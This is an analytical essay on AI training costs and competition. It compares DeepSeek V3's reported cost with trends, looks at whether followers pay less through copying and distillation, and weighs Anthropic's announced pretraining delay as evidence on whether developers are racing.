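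The comparison is useful even though the chips differ somewhat in speed and memory. V3 used about an eleventh as many chip-hours and operations as Llama, so it performed about the same number of operations per chip-hour. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

OpenAI's open model took fewer chip-hours to train than DeepSeek's V3. Nobody concluded from the $4 million cost of that training run that OpenAI develops models for $4 million, because its research spending that year was known to be in the billions. DeepSeek's figure for V3 should be read with the same caution.

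### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei mainly argued that V3 lay on an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out somewhat less than a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it to be worse by the equivalent of a factor of two in cost. On these assumptions, it would have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as they did.

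Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million. Amodei's description suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less than that, in which case V3 did no better than the trend. But he gave no exact number, and the fourfold rate and the factor of two were his own judgements. Patel and Han's experiments on small models imply that training efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year. At that rate, V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $21 million. Amodei also runs a competitor and argued in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his disclosure about Sonnet is useful whatever his motive.

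Comparing V3 with an older model gives a slightly different answer. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4. Both figures are for training one model, but GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier. The AI Index's rental estimate for GPT-4, $79 million, is 14 times V3's cost. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 11 over that period. V3 was also the better model, so on this comparison it was ahead of the trend. But part of the decline came from lower rental prices, which were not DeepSeek's doing.

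V3 was probably a good result close to the trend. Amodei called its engineering innovations "genuine and impressive" and found it notable that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

### Does a follower pay less?

If most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out what works, a company that learns this from the leader should be able to match the leader's model for less. In the invented ledger, the leader spends $614 million on R&D compute. A follower that already knew the right methods could skip the experiments and the failed run and spend $228 million, or 37% as much. If it still had to repeat half the experiments, it would spend $397 million, or 65% as much.

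Denain and Wu list several ways a follower could learn. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a company can study a rival's model or train on its outputs. It can also learn that something is possible and concentrate its effort there. They therefore expect followers to devote a larger share of R&D compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

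Denain and Wu consider this inconclusive because there are only three companies and the estimates are rough. A deeper weakness of the test is that a follower that learned a lot from the leader can put the money it saved on experiments into different ones, and its final-run share would then stay low. A better test would compare how much two developers spent in total to reach the same capability, but that requires a rule for allocating the cost of each company's shared research.

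Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how far copying can take a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4×10^24 operations to train, compared with about 4×10^25 for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

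But the leaders can copy too, especially when followers publish their models, and the leaders keep improving while a follower does its own training run. MiniMax and Z.ai have also still had to pay for experiments despite copying. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Training on a rival's outputs helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these may have contained 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion have been enough to distil R1. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of MiniMax's annual R&D compute spending. The evidence about Z.ai is much weaker. One of its models often identifies itself as Claude, but it could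 have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

The benefit of distillation varies a lot between tasks. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 62% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model still scored 93% in mathematics, but only 49% in science. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, and a leader can keep its best models private.

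A follower's low costs depend on the leader having paid for the exploration, so they don't show that the leader wasted money or that the follower could have reached the same result first. If the leader slowed down, a follower that wanted to keep advancing would have to pay for more of the exploration itself.

### What spending can show about racing

Developers are racing if they move faster or take more risks than they would if their rivals were further behind. High spending is consistent with racing, but it has other explanations.

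A large final training run mainly shows that the developer expected a larger model to be worth the money. Competition can even make final runs smaller. This may have happened with GPT-5, since Anthropic's lead in coding gave OpenAI a reason not to wait for a larger run.

Rising research compute is better evidence of effort, but it doesn't show the reason for that effort. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that companies spend more when training gets cheaper, because a more intelligent system is so valuable that they put all the savings into a better model. A company with no rivals could reinvest its savings for the same reason.

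Hardware commitments are even harder to interpret, because a developer can use the same chips for research or for customers. Anthropic's contracts are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they reflect what it expected to need when it signed them. Some deals also fit badly with an all-out race. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. A company whose overriding goal was to beat Anthropic would probably have kept those chips. But xAI was also planning a large expansion of the second site, so it had not given up on its own models.

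Customer demand explains much of the recent growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it would have needed many more chips to serve those customers even without a rival. At OpenAI, R&D fell from about 74% of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, as spending on inference grew faster. That looks more like a company meeting demand than one focused entirely on its next model. But OpenAI's R&D compute spending still grew, and customers tend to move to the best model, so a company may have to keep up with its rivals just to retain its sales.

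### Anthropic's training delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale capabilities research continued.

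Amodei presented the six-week delay as a sacrifice, calling it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead.

The delay fits a wider strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He rejects stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that pacing does not mean halting training.

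Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, think the delay matters much less. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the forecasters ask when anyone will have dangerous AI. If research continues, Anthropic can use the six weeks to find better methods and then train a better model in January. The commercial setback could therefore also be less than six weeks.

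The forecasters expect more from Anthropic's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

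Other critics object to the strategy itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He considers this a poor trade-off because Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait, which he calculates would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

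A few weeks earlier, Irving (2026) had described an intermediate option in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company could stop all its frontier training runs, and either stop or continue its small-scale capability research. It would move the affected staff to safety and product work, and resume if no one else paused. Anthropic's delay is narrower than either version because it applies to the pretraining of one model and has a planned end date.

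A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Neither had evidence about how Anthropic was using its chips. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to check.

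Spending figures would not settle the question. If the developer in the ledger postponed its final run by six weeks but kept paying for the 30,000 chips, the rent for those weeks would be about $60 million whether the chips sat idle, ran experiments or served customers. Anthropic has signed long contracts for much of its computing, so its quarterly accounts could look almost the same with or without such a delay.

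The delay is weak evidence that Anthropic is not racing as fast as it can. Losing time hurts a company that believes its rivals are close, but better security also protects its lead, because a competitor that stole the weights would catch up at once. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the business. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, although a newly listed company's shares can move for many reasons. It also reports that METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could therefore delay one run by six weeks and still be moving much faster overall.

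### Telling a race from ordinary growth

To tell whether developers are racing, an analyst needs to see how they respond to one another. The table lists some situations in which a race and ordinary growth would lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | In a race | In ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| A rival books a much larger cluster | The developer books more chips, although its sales forecast hasn't changed | Its bookings follow its own customers and funding |
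| Chips become scarce | It protects research, even if it has to turn away customers | It serves profitable customers first |
| A rival releases a better model | It shortens testing or accepts worse results in order to release sooner | It keeps to its usual testing |
| A rival delays training | It changes its own schedule, either to take the lead or because it no longer feels as much pressure | It keeps to its schedule |

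Matching increases in spending do not by themselves show that companies are responding to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic could both order more chips in the same month because a new method had made training more worthwhile, or because demand for coding tools had risen. An analyst can allow for this by comparing AI developers with companies that buy similar chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos, and so face the same chip prices but have different rivals. The dates on which developers signed contracts are also a better guide to timing than their accounts, where the spending often appears more than a year later.

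Data on how a developer divides its chips between customers and research would be especially informative. If Anthropic used most of the expensive short-term computing it bought in the third quarter of 2026 to serve customers, demand is enough to explain the purchase. If it used most of that computing for research while customers faced limits, a race would be a better explanation, but not the only one, since a company might also give up sales now for a model that would earn more later.

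Shortened testing would be stronger evidence of a race, because growing demand alone does not require a company to take more risks. An analyst could record the time between the end of training and release, which tests the developer ran, and whether it released a model that had failed one. The time alone could mislead, since automated tests are faster than tests run by people. Total cost would barely show a cut in testing. If the ledger's developer had spent $5 million of its $914 million on safety testing and then halved that spending, its full development cost would fall by less than 0.3%.

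Some decisions are evidence against a race, such as OpenAI's reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. But one decision doesn't show how the company usually behaves. An analyst would also need to know how often developers overruled similar concerns, and whether they did so more often just after a rival's release.

Anthropic's delay will provide a test in January 2027 of whether AI companies are in a race. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor releases a much stronger model first and Anthropic then starts training before finishing its security work, that would be good evidence of a race. Waiting until the work is done, even if Anthropic loses its lead, would be good evidence against one. Anthropic would have to state in advance what would count as finishing the work for outsiders to tell which had happened.
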